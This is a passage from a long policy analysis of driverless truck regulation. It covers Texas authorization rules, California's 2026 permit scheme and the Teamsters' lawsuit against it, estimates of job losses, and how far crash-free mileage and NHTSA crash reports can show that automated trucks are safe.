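- have the necessary title, registration and insurance.

It must also give the state's Department of Public Safety a plan that tells police and emergency crews how to deal with the vehicle. Much of the declaration repeats conditions from 2017, but the minimal risk condition and the emergency plan are new, and they bring Texas close to what Arizona has required since 2021.

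Authorization is still largely based on self-certification, so a company could honestly sign every statement even if its software had a serious but undiscovered fault. More importantly, the department can now suspend or revoke an authorization if the vehicles endanger the public. Texas had no specific power to do this under the 2017 law. The new power covers trucks as well as robotaxis, unlike Arizona's suspension procedure.

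The new rule covers trips without a human driver, so a truck with a safety driver needs no authorization. It is less clear whether a truck with an observer needs one, but it would have been hard to argue that Aurora's observers were human drivers under the law, since they had no duty to drive and the company called the trips driverless.

Aurora drove at least its first 370,000 driverless miles before Texas began requiring authorization, but its trucks without observers started in July 2026 and needed authorization from the start. Kodiak will need it for the highway service between Dallas and Houston. Its sand trucks don't need it while they stay on private roads, because the law applies only to public roads.

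## California's permits and the dispute over a human in the cab, 2023 to 2026

California banned automated trucks rated at 10,001 pounds or more until April 28, 2026, when its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that let companies apply for permits. A company must drive 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 with nobody in the driver's seat before it can haul freight commercially. In August 2026, the DMV issued the first permits, for supervised testing only, to Aurora and Kodiak. A few days earlier, the Teamsters union had sued to overturn the rules. The legislature had twice passed bills requiring a human in these trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

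### The ban and the vetoes

A 2012 law opened California's roads to automated cars, but the DMV's detailed rules excluded heavy vehicles from both testing and deployment, including tractor-trailers and even the lightest of Gatik's box trucks. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, writes that no other state had such a ban, and that it was partly a response to unions' long-standing objections about jobs. Federal rules treat a truck in interstate commerce as a commercial vehicle from 10,001 pounds, so the ban may also have been convenient for the DMV, which did not have to work out how drug tests, limits on working hours and roadside inspections would apply to an automated truck.

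Because the ban was a regulation, the DMV could lift it without a vote in the legislature. Unions wanted a law that the DMV could not change. Fortune (2023) reported on a union rally that January, where a truck driver named Fry told the crowd, "You cannot program instinct into a computer." Fry described getting a car loose from his truck. He said he knew not to slam on the brakes, and that he pulled over slowly and drove beside some bushes until they pushed the car free.

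Later that year, the legislature passed a bill to keep driverless heavy trucks off the roads, and Newsom vetoed it (Mishra, 2026). His reason was that existing law already gave the state enough authority to regulate them, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026). He vetoed a similar bill in 2024. The DMV's ban on driverless trucks remained after the vetoes, and the DMV could still decide whether to lift it.

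The department published its first draft in April 2025 and revised it that December and again in January 2026, taking public comments on each version. The revisions loosened some conditions. The first draft would have required a special permit for everyone who helps the vehicles remotely, according to *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley. The final rules require one only for remote drivers, so a company such as Aurora, which uses only remote assistants, does not need these permits.

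### Getting permission to test with a safety driver

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires an applicant to test its trucks in controlled conditions that resemble each planned operational design domain before testing them on public roads. The applicant must also hold the usual federal and state motor carrier registrations and show that it could pay $5 million in damages. The fee is $3,600 for up to ten trucks and 20 safety drivers, and the permit lasts two years.

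Each safety driver needs the right class of license, no more than one violation point in the past three years, and no drunk-driving conviction in the past ten. The company must train its drivers on the system and in defensive driving, and the drivers must take drug tests and obey the limits on working hours. However, the rules don't expressly require a company to check that its drivers are watching the road, and failing to check was Uber's most serious mistake in supervising its Tempe tests.

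The applicant also has to describe its safety case, which must address 14 areas:

- how the company will use the trucks, and the likely hazards
- the operational design domain
- the design of the system
- how the system fits into the vehicle
- testing, including how it deals with failed tests
- how the system communicates with people
- the company's procedures for managing safety risks
- maintenance and fleet operations
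- remote operations
- how the company responds to incidents and investigates them
- what it does after a crash
- how police and emergency crews deal with the truck
- cybersecurity
- how the company prevents misuse.

Four of these areas apply only once the company wants to remove the driver: the operational design domain, remote operations, emergency crews and misuse.

The DMV receives a "comprehensive description" of the safety case and the evidence behind it, so its reviewers may never see the evidence itself unless they ask for it. A description could well reveal a careless testing process, but probably not a fault like TuSimple's, where a computer kept an old steering command. The DMV must tell an applicant within ten business days whether any documents are missing, but the testing rules set no deadline for the full review.

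### Which miles count

To apply for driverless testing, a company must complete 500,000 miles in automated mode with a safety driver. At least 100,000 must be in California, within the domain where the company intends to run without a safety driver. The other 400,000 can come from other states if the roads and conditions are comparable and the company gives California the same reports on mileage, crashes, hard braking and system failures that it would owe for testing there.

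Aurora should easily meet the out-of-state share. Its commercial mileage, most of it supervised, grew by about 800,000 in the three months to the end of April 2026, so it drives 400,000 miles in about six weeks. But it is unclear whether a company can count miles it drove before it had a California permit. The rule requires 500,000 miles "with a valid Drivered Testing Permit" and allows "up to 400,000 of these miles" to be driven outside California. Read literally, this excludes all the miles Aurora and Kodiak drove in Texas before August 2026. A more generous reading is that the permit requirement applies only to the California miles, since no company needs the permit to drive in Texas.

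The miles must also cover "all conditions" in which the truck will run driverless. A company that wants to run in winter rain or fog in the Central Valley has to test in them, because half a million miles on dry summer highways would earn permission only for dry conditions.

### Taking the driver out

The second application is for a permit to test with nobody in the driver's seat. The company certifies that its system is Level 4 or 5 and can obey traffic law, and describes how the truck reaches a minimal risk condition. It must monitor the truck continuously over a communications link with a backup network. It must also tell local authorities the roads, days and times it will use for testing, though they have no power to refuse.

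A company's plan for police and emergency crews must explain how its truck will enter an inspection station without endangering anyone. Staff must answer an emergency phone line within 30 seconds. Heavy trucks still have to stop at the highway patrol's weigh stations, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance's enhanced inspection for driverless trucks would otherwise let them bypass such stations, so a truck on Interstate 10 could lose some of its time advantage at the California border.

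The announcement also describes a new power for local officials to clear automated vehicles from an emergency zone, with a two-minute limit for companies to redirect their fleets. But the rules list this duty among those for vehicles under 10,001 pounds. For a truck heading toward a wildfire or chemical spill, officials would probably have to rely on the phone line and traffic controls at the scene.

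The requirements for remote workers depend on what they do. A remote driver, who steers or brakes, needs a DMV permit, a commercial license where the truck requires one, and a record as good as a safety driver's. Remote drivers must also take drug tests and obey the limits on working hours. A remote assistant needs only an ordinary driver's license and the company's training. These rules partly settle a question FMCSA has left open since 2019, but a tired assistant could still legally help guide an 80,000-pound truck.

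Both kinds of worker must be able to stop the truck "in its current travel path," which could mean a lane of an interstate. This ability would help an officer at an accident scene who needs a slow-moving truck to stop at once. At 65 mph, stopping in the lane could cause a worse crash than the one it was meant to prevent. Aurora's software normally chooses where to pull over, so the company would need clear instructions on when an assistant may override that choice.

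### Permission to haul freight

After another 500,000 miles, this time without a driver, the company can apply to deploy. The mileage clause in California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* is ambiguous about how many miles must be driven in California. It requires 500,000 supervised and 500,000 driverless miles, but allows up to 400,000 "on either" permit to be driven in other states. The limit could be 400,000 miles in total, which would leave 600,000 for California, or 400,000 for each kind of testing, which would leave 200,000. Covington reads it the second way, which is probably right because the clause separately requires at least 100,000 driverless miles in California.

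It is also unclear whether a company can charge for freight it carries during testing. The testing rules forbid charging passengers but don't mention freight charges. The deployment rules define deployment to include "transporting property for a fee" outside an authorized testing program. Revenue from freight would make a million test miles much cheaper to drive.

The DMV must approve a complete application if the company's testing satisfies it that the ADS does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of a crash or injury. The standard in the previous version was whether vehicles were "safe to operate on public roads." The new wording is more realistic, since no truck is free of risk, but Covington points out that the rules never define "unreasonable risk." Officials could compare a truck's crash rate with that of human drivers, or check whether the company has dealt with each hazard it knows about.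 A truck with a good record and one serious unsolved fault might pass the first test and fail the second. Applicants won't know which test the DMV will use until it has decided a few cases.

A company with permission to deploy needs a new approval if it wants to:

- change the level of automation
- use a new type of road
- raise the top speed by more than 15 mph
- operate in a new area
- remove a restriction, such as a ban on driving in rain
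- add a different make or model of truck
- change the days or hours of operation.

For a heavy truck, each application requires another 250,000 test miles, up to 200,000 of which can be driven in other states. This requirement would have slowed Aurora considerably. Between July 2025 and July 2026, the company added night driving, rain, new routes and International tractors in Texas and neighboring states, and all four changes are on California's list. Applying for them one at a time could have required another million test miles, so a company in California would do better to combine changes in one application.

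The list does not include new software versions. An applicant has to name the version it is using, but an update that changes how the truck brakes or merges needs approval only if it also falls under one of the seven headings. This lets companies fix faults quickly, but a year after the DMV approves one version, trucks could be running a quite different one.

### Loads and roads that stay off limits

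At every permit stage, California bars automated trucks from household moves, oversize loads, hazardous cargo that requires warning placards, and bulk liquids that require a special license endorsement. It also bars heavy automated vehicles from carrying passengers, except for small buses that public bodies or universities help to run. FMCSA excluded similar cargo when it let Aurora use warning beacons, and it also excluded double trailers, which California does not exclude.

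Driverless trucks must keep to specified routes that are legal for their size and weight. They can't use local roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, except on a direct route between places such as terminals, warehouses and fuel stations. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department defined "direct route" to make the restriction clear and enforceable. A truck could use a slow street to reach a warehouse, but not drive through a residential area to avoid traffic.

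### Reports, traffic violations and penalties

During testing, a company must send the DMV monthly reports on its mileage, hard braking and system failures. Once it tests without a driver, it must also report each time a truck gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs someone to move it. After deployment, the mileage and stuck-truck reports become quarterly. Texas and Arizona require far less reporting, but California's figures will still have gaps.

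Reports of system failures replace a simpler count of how often a human took over from the ADS. A company now reports a takeover only if a malfunction caused it. It must report such a takeover even if a simulation predicted that no crash would have followed, but it still decides what counts as a malfunction. If a safety driver takes over because the truck is too close to another vehicle, the takeover might not appear in the figures.

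The hard-braking rule seems to suit cars better than trucks. It covers braking at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second. A loaded truck that stops from 55 mph in FMCSA's average of 196 feet slows at almost exactly that rate. A full tractor-trailer could therefore make something close to an emergency stop without triggering a report, while a car would pass the threshold well before reaching its braking limit. The definition of a stuck vehicle has a similar weakness, because it covers only stops in a traffic lane and leaves out a truck that breaks down on the shoulder, where trucks are supposed to stop.

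Since July 1, 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the company responsible for the automated driving system when an automated vehicle breaks a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. Arizona sends its tickets to the vehicle's owner. California's notice carries no fine under these rules, but it gives the DMV a record of violations and a reason to demand data.

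If the DMV finds a problem, it can limit the number of trucks, the area, the hours or the weather in which they run. It can also order the company to put a safety driver or support worker back in the truck. It can act immediately if it sees an "imminent hazard." Arizona's procedure for suspending unsafe automated vehicles excludes nearly all tractor-trailers, so California would have been much better able to respond to TuSimple's 2022 crash.

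### How long a million miles would take

The time needed depends on the number of trucks and on how many out-of-state miles the DMV accepts. The table assumes that a truck with one safety driver covers 2,500 miles a week, the figure Otto's test driver gave for a human driver. It assumes that a driverless truck covers 4,000, as Aurora's busiest trucks did in Texas. It excludes review time.

| Trucks | Driving all one million miles | Driving only the 200,000 California miles |
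|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65 weeks | 13 weeks |
| 10 | 33 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 50 | 7 weeks | Under 2 weeks |

The DMV's reviews could easily take longer than the required driving. The DMV has 30 business days to say whether a deployment application is complete and another 30 to ask for corrections, or about three months in total. It must also give the public 30 days' notice before it approves driverless vehicles. If each of the two later reviews took three months, a ten-truck fleet that started in mid-August 2026 could begin commercial service around October 2027. If the fleet had to drive only the California miles, it could begin around April 2027.

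Both dates are optimistic, since they hold only if every truck works full weeks from the first day and the company never stops to fix a fault. Aurora took up to 17 months to reach 500,000 driverless miles in Texas, where it needed no approval to add routes. At that pace, a company starting from nothing would not reach deployment in California until well into 2028. Sidley notes that California is the only state to require a set number of test miles. Whether a million miles is enough to show that a truck is safe is a separate statistical question.

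### The first permits

The DMV gave the first heavy-truck permits to Aurora and Kodiak in the first half of August 2026. By August 17, Kodiak had a handful of trucks on the road, mostly around its Mountain View office, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026). Don Burnette, Kodiak's chief executive, called the new rules "a major unlock for freight innovation" (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*).

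For now, the permits let the two companies do in California what Otto did in Ohio in 2016, with stricter reporting. Their main value is that they could open a route to Los Angeles, since Aurora already runs trucks between Fort Worth and Phoenix, and Interstate 10 continues from Phoenix to Los Angeles.

### The Teamsters' lawsuit

Teamsters California (2026), the union's state organization, announced its suit against the DMV on August 5. The case is in Alameda County Superior Court and also names other state agencies and their leaders. The union wants the court to stop the DMV from enforcing the rules and to declare that the state adopted them improperly.

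The union's main argument is that the DMV broke the California Administrative Procedure Act by adopting a major rule without a proper economic analysis, Riquelmy reports in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*. According to NEFI, a fuel industry association, the DMV used a shorter process meant for rules with less than $50 million in first-year costs or benefits. Above that amount, the state must prepare a fuller assessment. The union says that skipping this assessment kept the public from commenting properly on the effect on jobs. It also argues that the DMV failed to consider the danger to other motorists.

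The $50 million threshold could decide the case, and whether the rules meet it may depend on which year the court considers. In the first year after adoption, the trucks will mostly be testing with safety drivers aboard, so few if any drivers will lose their jobs. Once companies can deploy, the threshold is easy to reach. Aurora expects about $400,000 a year in revenue from each truck, so 125 trucks would bring in $50 million. The pay of about 830 drivers earning $60,000 a year would also total $50 million. Those figures would make it hard to call the rules minor, particularly since the DMV itself promoted them as opening the California market to automated freight.

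The union's complaint about secrecy is weaker. In April, its leaders accused the DMV of making policy "behind closed doors," according to Overdrive's *Teamsters vow fight after California clears road for autonomous trucks*. But the department had published three versions of the rules for comment, and the document explaining its changes and answering the comments is 278 pages long, according to Sidley. DMV Director Steve Gordon said the rules would help the industry grow while improving safety and accountability. The union's complaint that companies still won't fully disclose their safety data is stronger. California's reports should help, but companies can black out whatever they justify as confidential.

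The suit did not stop the DMV from issuing permits a few days later. In late August, Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute criticized the suit in *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) as obstruction by a union that had adapted well to earlier changes in transportation. If the union wins, the old ban would presumably return while the DMV prepares the missing analysis, but the department could then adopt much the same rules again. A court victory would delay driverless trucks but would not by itself require a human in the cab.

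Newsom's term ends in January 2027, and California's next governor could also tell the DMV to tighten the rules or sign a bill like the two that Newsom vetoed.

### Would a human make the trucks safer?

California's vetoed bills would have required a person in heavy trucks hauling freight commercially, even at Level 4. The federal rule for trucks up to Level 3, Pennsylvania's 2018 testing guidance and Ohio's H.B. 608 also called for a human in the vehicle, but for narrower purposes.

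A person in the cab can prevent some crashes. If a truck drifts slowly out of its lane or misreads a construction zone, an alert driver has time to correct it. Fry's story is an example of an odd situation that engineers might never have tested. A person can also set out warning triangles, check the load and talk to the police.

But Fry was driving the truck, whereas a safety driver mostly watches. The crashes in Tempe and Tucson showed that a safety driver may be distracted or have too little time to react. A human is therefore most useful early on, when the system still makes frequent mistakes and the driver has reason to stay alert.

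This supports California's requirement for a safety driver during the first 500,000 miles and its power to order a driver back into the cab if a problem appears. It is a weaker argument for requiring one permanently. An inattentive supervisor adds little to a truck that has a good record of driving without human help, and the DMV should not approve a truck for driverless use unless it has such a record. The safety argument for a permanent requirement would be much stronger if the DMV approved trucks on too little evidence.

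### How many jobs are at stake

Estimates of how many Californians drive trucks for a living vary widely. At the 2023 rally, Lindsay Dougherty of the Teamsters said the state had 500,000 commercial truck drivers. Bonk (2026), in *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*, reports the union's warning that the rules could eventually put around 400,000 people out of work. That figure combines more than 200,000 employees with a similar number of self-employed drivers, which explains why some reports of the lawsuit give only half as many. Hoodline (2026) cites a Los Angeles Times figure of more than 130,000.

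The union's figure of 400,000 includes every driver, but automation is unlikely to be able to replace them all for many years. The rules exclude several kinds of cargo, and many other drivers work on local deliveries, where they unload goods and deal with customers. Long highway trips between warehouses are the easiest to automate, so the first job losses would be mostly among long-distance drivers. Some could move to local work, hauling trailers between terminals and customers, but Aurora already plans to drive many loads straight to the customer's gate.

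The number of trucks also limits how quickly jobs could disappear. Aurora's busiest trucks cover about 1.8 times as many miles a year as a human driver, so each could do the work of nearly two long-distance drivers. At that rate, replacing 400,000 drivers would take more than 220,000 trucks. Aurora has a very ambitious goal of 30,000 trucks nationwide by 2030. If a fifth of them worked in California, they would do the work of about 11,000 drivers, or 8 percent of the Los Angeles Times total. Other developers would add more trucks, but all of them would first need permits.

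Losing 11,000 jobs in a few years would still be serious for the people involved. Supporters of the technology reply that trucking companies already struggle to find and keep drivers, an argument that appears in ABC7's *California approves testing of driverless semi-trucks despite union pushback*. If so, companies could automate partly by not replacing drivers who leave, which would soften the loss for current drivers but would not help anyone hoping to enter the trade. Driverless trucks also need technicians and remote assistants, though a company would save little if it hired one for every driver it replaced.

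The better driverless trucks drive, the more jobs they threaten, so the employment argument holds even if the trucks are safe. Requiring a human in every cab would protect many of those jobs, but the federal limit on working hours would then apply. The trucks would lose most of their advantage, and few companies would buy them. The DMV's permit process is a poor place to settle this, because the DMV considers only whether a truck is safe, insured and legally equipped. The legislature could weigh drivers' livelihoods against cheaper freight, and could also pay for retraining or income support instead of keeping people in the cab.

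## What the mileage and crash record can show

In July 2026, Aurora reported hundreds of thousands of driverless miles with no collision that it attributed to its automated driving system, and by October its total had passed 500,000 miles. A clean record of that length rules out the possibility that the trucks are very dangerous, but it is too short to show that they crash less often than trucks with human drivers. It also provides almost no evidence about fatal crashes, because so few occur per mile.

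### The rule of three

Suppose a truck has the same small probability of crashing, F, on every mile. Its chance of getting through one mile safely is 1 − F, and its chance of getting through N miles is (1 − F)^N, which is very close to e^(−FN) when F is small. The more dangerous the truck, the less likely it is to have a clean record. To find the worst crash rate that still fits a clean record reasonably well, set that chance at 5 percent:

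e^(−FN) = 0.05, so FN = 2.996, and F is about 3/N.

After N miles without a crash, the 95 percent upper limit on the crash rate is about 3/N crashes per mile, which statisticians call the rule of three. A truck with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of driving that far without a crash. The actual rate could be anywhere below the limit, even close to zero, so the limit is not an estimate of it.

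| Crash-free miles | Where the figure comes from | Upper limit per million miles | Equivalent to one crash every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370,000 | Aurora, April 2026 | 8.1 | 123,000 miles |
| 440,000 | Aurora, June 2026 | 6.8 | 147,000 miles |
| 500,000 | Aurora, October 2026 | 6 | 167,000 miles |
| 1 million | California's minimum before deployment | 3 | 333,000 miles |

The table is favorable to both Aurora and California. Aurora has claimed only that its system caused no collisions, which does not rule out collisions with other causes. California counts 500,000 miles driven with a safety driver toward its million-mile requirement and does not require any of the miles to be crash-free.

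### Miles needed to match human drivers

Kalra and Paddock used this reasoning in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research institute RAND, to ask how far automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmarks were the 2013 rates for all US motor vehicles: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven. Because many drivers never report minor crashes, they also used a higher estimate of 382 crashes over the same distance.

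The table applies the rule of three to their rates. The last column gives the chance that a vehicle no better than the human average would drive 500,000 miles without the event.

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed to match it | Chance of a clean 500,000 miles at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash, including unreported ones | 3.82 | 0.8 million | 15% |
| Reported crash | 1.9 | 1.6 million | 39% |
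| Reported injury | 0.77 | 3.9 million | 68% |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 99.5% |

An average vehicle would therefore have about a two-in-five chance of completing Aurora's mileage without a reported crash. A truck driver covering 2,500 miles a week would take a little under four years to drive the same 500,000 miles, and a crash-free record over that period would surprise few employers.

The record shows almost nothing about the risk of deaths, because even a truck ten times as deadly as the average vehicle would have a 95 percent chance of driving 500,000 miles without killing anyone.

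These are minimum distances, because a single crash raises the upper limit from 3/N to about 4.7/N. A company would then need 2.5 million miles for that limit to match the rate of reported crashes. Measuring a death rate takes much longer than putting a limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20 percent would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. A test fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 400 years to cover that distance.

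A commercial fleet could provide some of these answers sooner. If Aurora had 200 driverless trucks and each drove 4,000 miles a week, they would cover 1.6 million miles in two weeks, but 275 million miles would take more than six years. With the 30,000 trucks Aurora is aiming for, 275 million miles would take less than three weeks. Strong mileage evidence about deaths can therefore come only from a fleet that is already large. Over those 275 million miles, a fleet that only matched the human average would be expected to kill about three people.

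### A benchmark for highway trucks

The 2013 rates are old and combine tractor-trailers with cars, buses and motorcycles on every kind of road. Kalra and Paddock used them because they were considering vehicles that could drive anywhere. Aurora's trucks drive almost entirely on interstates, so a better benchmark would be the rates for human-driven tractor-trailers on the same roads, at the same hours and in the same weather.

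Interstates have no intersections, usually have a median separating oncoming traffic, and rarely have pedestrians, so a truck should have fewer crashes per mile there than on city streets, whoever is driving. If comparable human-driven trucks had half as many crashes per mile on interstates as on all roads, an ADS that only equaled human drivers on interstates would look twice as safe when compared with the all-road rate. Showing that it matched the interstate rate would also take twice as many crash-free miles as showing that it matched the all-road rate.

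Weather has a similar effect. Bad weather often restricted Aurora's driverless operations in 2025, so its early driverless miles were disproportionately driven in good weather, whereas human drivers' crash rates include driving in storms.

Safety comparisons with human drivers also depend on which drivers are included. Kalra and Paddock cite federal figures that alcohol is involved in 41 percent of all fatal crashes, distraction in 10 percent and fatigue in 2.5 percent, though these factors did not necessarily cause the crashes. An ADS avoids all three, but a comparison with all motorists overstates the benefit for trucking, where drivers already face alcohol tests and limits on working hours.

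Correcting for how the 2013 figures count crashes makes the comparison more favorable to automated vehicles. The figures count each crash once, even if it involved two vehicles, but divide by the miles that both vehicles drove. If every crash involved two vehicles, the average vehicle would be in 3.8 reported crashes per million miles, not 1.9. A developer counts every crash its truck is in, so it should compare its rate with the higher figure, unless it leaves out the crashes it considers someone else's fault.

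None of these adjustments would change the conclusion about deaths. If the right fatal-crash rate for trucks were twice the rate in the table, a company would still need to drive about 138 million miles without a fatal crash, or 275 times what Aurora has driven. The choice of benchmark could easily decide the result for ordinary crashes, where Aurora is within a few million miles of having enough data.

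### Whether the miles belong together

The rule of three also assumes a constant crash rate. Since it launched, Aurora has changed its software, hardware and truck model, and has added night driving, rain and new routes.

An engineer could insist on restarting the count after every change. The trucks without an observer started work in July 2026. Aurora's driverless total grew by about 60,000 miles between June and October. Even if those trucks drove all of these miles, the upper limit on their crash rate would be 50 per million miles, or one crash every 20,000 miles, a distance a human driver would cover in eight weeks.

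It is reasonable to give miles driven before an update partial weight, and less when the update affects braking, steering or perception. Restarting the count is too strict in most cases because a new version usually keeps most of the old one's abilities, but an update can also introduce a fault that could not have shown up in earlier driving. How much weight to give the old miles is a matter of judgment, and outsiders would need to know what had changed to make that judgment.

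Aurora's mileage also can't show how its trucks would perform on roads they have never driven, because the company decided when to open each route and its miles come from roads it considered ready.

An observer was also within reach of the controls for most of the 500,000 miles. A single intervention could have prevented a crash that would have ended the clean record, so the total would be much more informative if Aurora published how many times observers intervened.

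### What companies must report about crashes

Since 2021, NHTSA has required the developers and operators it names to report crashes involving automated vehicles. The current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It covers any impact on a publicly accessible road that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death, even if the automated vehicle doesn't touch anything. For example, when an automated truck brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide, the company must report the crash if someone alleges that the truck contributed to it and the crash meets the reporting criteria.

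A crash qualifies only if the automated driving system (ADS) was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. "Engaged" includes an attempt to switch the system on, even if the system rejects it. Under this wording, TuSimple could not have argued that its 2022 crash did not qualify.

A company has five days to report a crash after learning that:

- someone died or went to a hospital for treatment
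- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an air bag deployed
- a tow truck took away any of the vehicles.

A company must report other crashes by the middle of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Even if the damage is less, it must report a crash in which its vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or object. A company that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

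Before the 2025 changes, ADS developers had to report every crash on a public road, as the truck developer Embark pointed out in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Reports ADS, ADAS 12-Month Crash Data*. They no longer have to report a minor crash in which another vehicle hits theirs and does $1,000 of damage or less. Counts from before and after June 2025 are therefore hard to compare, because a fall in reported crashes could come from the new threshold instead of better driving.

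The most serious gap is the lack of mileage data. Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far they drive. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency has not adjusted its crash counts for distance or for the conditions in which the vehicles operate. A company with ten crashes may be much safer than one with two, because it may have driven many more miles.

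Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of what happened. An outsider would need the software version to decide which miles to group together, and the other two items to understand what caused a crash.

Private roads are another gap. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that at the end of June 2026, Kodiak had 35 trucks working in the Permian Basin with nobody in the cab. They drive mostly on roads leased for the oilfield, where crashes probably fall outside the order. The largest group of heavy trucks with empty cabs may therefore be almost absent from the federal crash record.

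The 30-second limit could also exclude some crashes into broken-down vehicles, which matter particularly for trucks. If a driverless truck breaks down and a car hits it on the shoulder ten minutes later, the order covers the crash only if the ADS was still engaged. Carriers that use warning beacons must separately report certain crashes to FMCSA, which may cover some of these cases.

The order lasts for three years from April 24, 2025. In 2026, NHTSA requested approval to collect the reports for another three years.

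### Thirty-seven crashes without a mileage

In NHTSA's *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) counted 1,493 crashes reported between July 2021 and June 2025 in which a vehicle's ADS had been engaged in the 30 seconds before impact. Heavy vehicles were involved in 37 of them, or 2.5 percent, and nearly all the rest involved light vehicles.

The presentation sorts the light-vehicle crashes by type and by whether a safety driver was present. For heavy vehicles it gives only the total of 37 crashes, so it does not show how many caused injuries. NHTSA could publish a similar breakdown for heavy vehicles, including injuries, because its reporting form records the worst injury alleged and its analysts already identified whether each vehicle had a safety driver.

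Almost all of the 37 probably had someone aboard. TuSimple had driven only hundreds of miles with empty cabs by August 2022, and Aurora had been running its driverless service for only two months when the period ended. The 37 are therefore mainly a record of supervised testing.

A TuSimple truck that crashed in 2022 had a safety driver and a test engineer aboard, and nobody was injured. Embark said it had had no crashes that it needed to report to NHTSA or FMCSA since its founding in 2016, but it never put a driverless truck into service.

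The 37 crashes can't be judged as a good or bad record without the total mileage. If automated trucks drove 10 million miles in those four years, they would have had 3.7 crashes per million miles, almost exactly the 2013 human rate that includes unreported crashes. If they drove 30 million miles, the rate would be 1.2, about a third of the human rate. A federal requirement to report mileage alongside crashes would show which estimate is closer, and it would add very little work for companies that already announce their mileage totals to investors.

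### Zero attributed collisions

Aurora describes its record as "zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions." The Aurora Driver is the company's ADS, and the phrase covers only collisions that Aurora judges the system to have caused. A truck can be in several crashes without any being attributed to the Aurora Driver.

Aurora's *Detecting and responding to a sideswipe* shows how the two counts differ. A vehicle drifted toward an Aurora truck at more than 65 mph. The truck's automated driving system detected it and planned to move onto the shoulder, but the vehicle hit the left side of the trailer. A safety driver aboard then took control, slowed down and pulled over. This was a collision, but few people would blame the truck for it. The collision would also not have counted in the driverless total, because the truck had a safety driver.

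It makes sense to separate crashes by cause, because a company can't prevent every inattentive driver from running into its vehicles. In the NHTSA data on light vehicles, the automated vehicle was the one struck in 97 percent of rear-end crashes. But the struck vehicle may still have helped cause the crash, for example if its ADS braked sharply for a harmless shadow. Human drivers also avoid some crashes that would have been another person's fault.

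The company itself decides whether to attribute a crash to its automated driving system (ADS), and it has an interest in the answer. TuSimple at first blamed human error for its 2022 crash, and a company that classified the crash that way could have reported no collisions attributed to its ADS.

The benchmark for attributed collisions should also include only the crashes that human truck drivers cause. If they caused half of their reported crashes, and driving on interstates halved that rate again, the benchmark would fall from 1.9 to about 0.5 per million miles. A company would then need more than 6 million miles without an attributed collision to match it. Aurora could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing a short account of every collision in its driverless miles, so that others could judge the cause.

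### What a safety case adds

Developers use a safety case as well as mileage to decide whether to remove the driver. A safety case can address dangers that a developer's trucks have never encountered on the road. Aurora (2025) organized the fourth edition of its voluntary safety report around its safety case and the 12 safety elements that NHTSA asks developers to cover.

TuSimple's crash is a good argument for this approach. The company said it was the first crash it had been responsible for in 7.2 million miles of testing. By the rule of three, that many miles without such a crash would give an upper limit of about 0.4 crashes per million miles. That limit is reassuring, but nobody could have used it to detect an old steering command still pending in a computer. An engineer who asked what would happen if a command arrived late might have found the fault quickly.

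But a safety case covers only the hazards that people think to list. If nobody thinks of the late command, the case can look complete while the fault remains. People who want to launch a truck also tend to look for evidence that it is ready.

Kodiak rated its own safety case 93 percent complete, up from 84 percent in February 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. The figure is the share of claims and evidence that Kodiak itself considers "materially complete." Outsiders can't tell from it which items matter most, and one missing claim about steering could matter more than 50 finished claims about paperwork.

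An outside audit could make up for some of this. An auditor can check that the evidence exists, that the company followed its own procedures and that someone has the authority to stop a launch. These checks matter because carelessness about procedures contributed to the crashes in Tempe and Tucson. They don't measure how well the truck drives, and their value depends on what the company let the auditor see. A public statement that an audit took place is much weaker evidence than the auditor's findings.

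Compliance with federal vehicle standards provides even less assurance. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) recall an earlier RAND warning that an automated vehicle could meet every standard and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall."

### Replaying fatal crashes

Simulation lets a developer test its software in crashes too dangerous to stage. Aurora has simulated past fatal truck crashes on Interstate 45, the road between Dallas and Houston. In such a study, engineers rebuild the scene from crash records, put their software in place of the human driver and see whether the crash still happens. They can then change a speed or a distance and run the simulation again.

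Simulating past fatal crashes can show whether the software would have handled the same situations on the same road. If it would also have hit a stopped car, the company learns about an important failure without hurting anyone.

However, a study of past crashes contains only situations in which human drivers failed. Suppose that in a million difficult situations, human drivers would crash in 10 and the software would crash in 20 others. Replaying the 10 human crashes would show the software avoiding all of them, even though it would crash twice as often overall. To find the software's 20 crashes, the company would also have to simulate a large sample of situations that human drivers handled without crashing.

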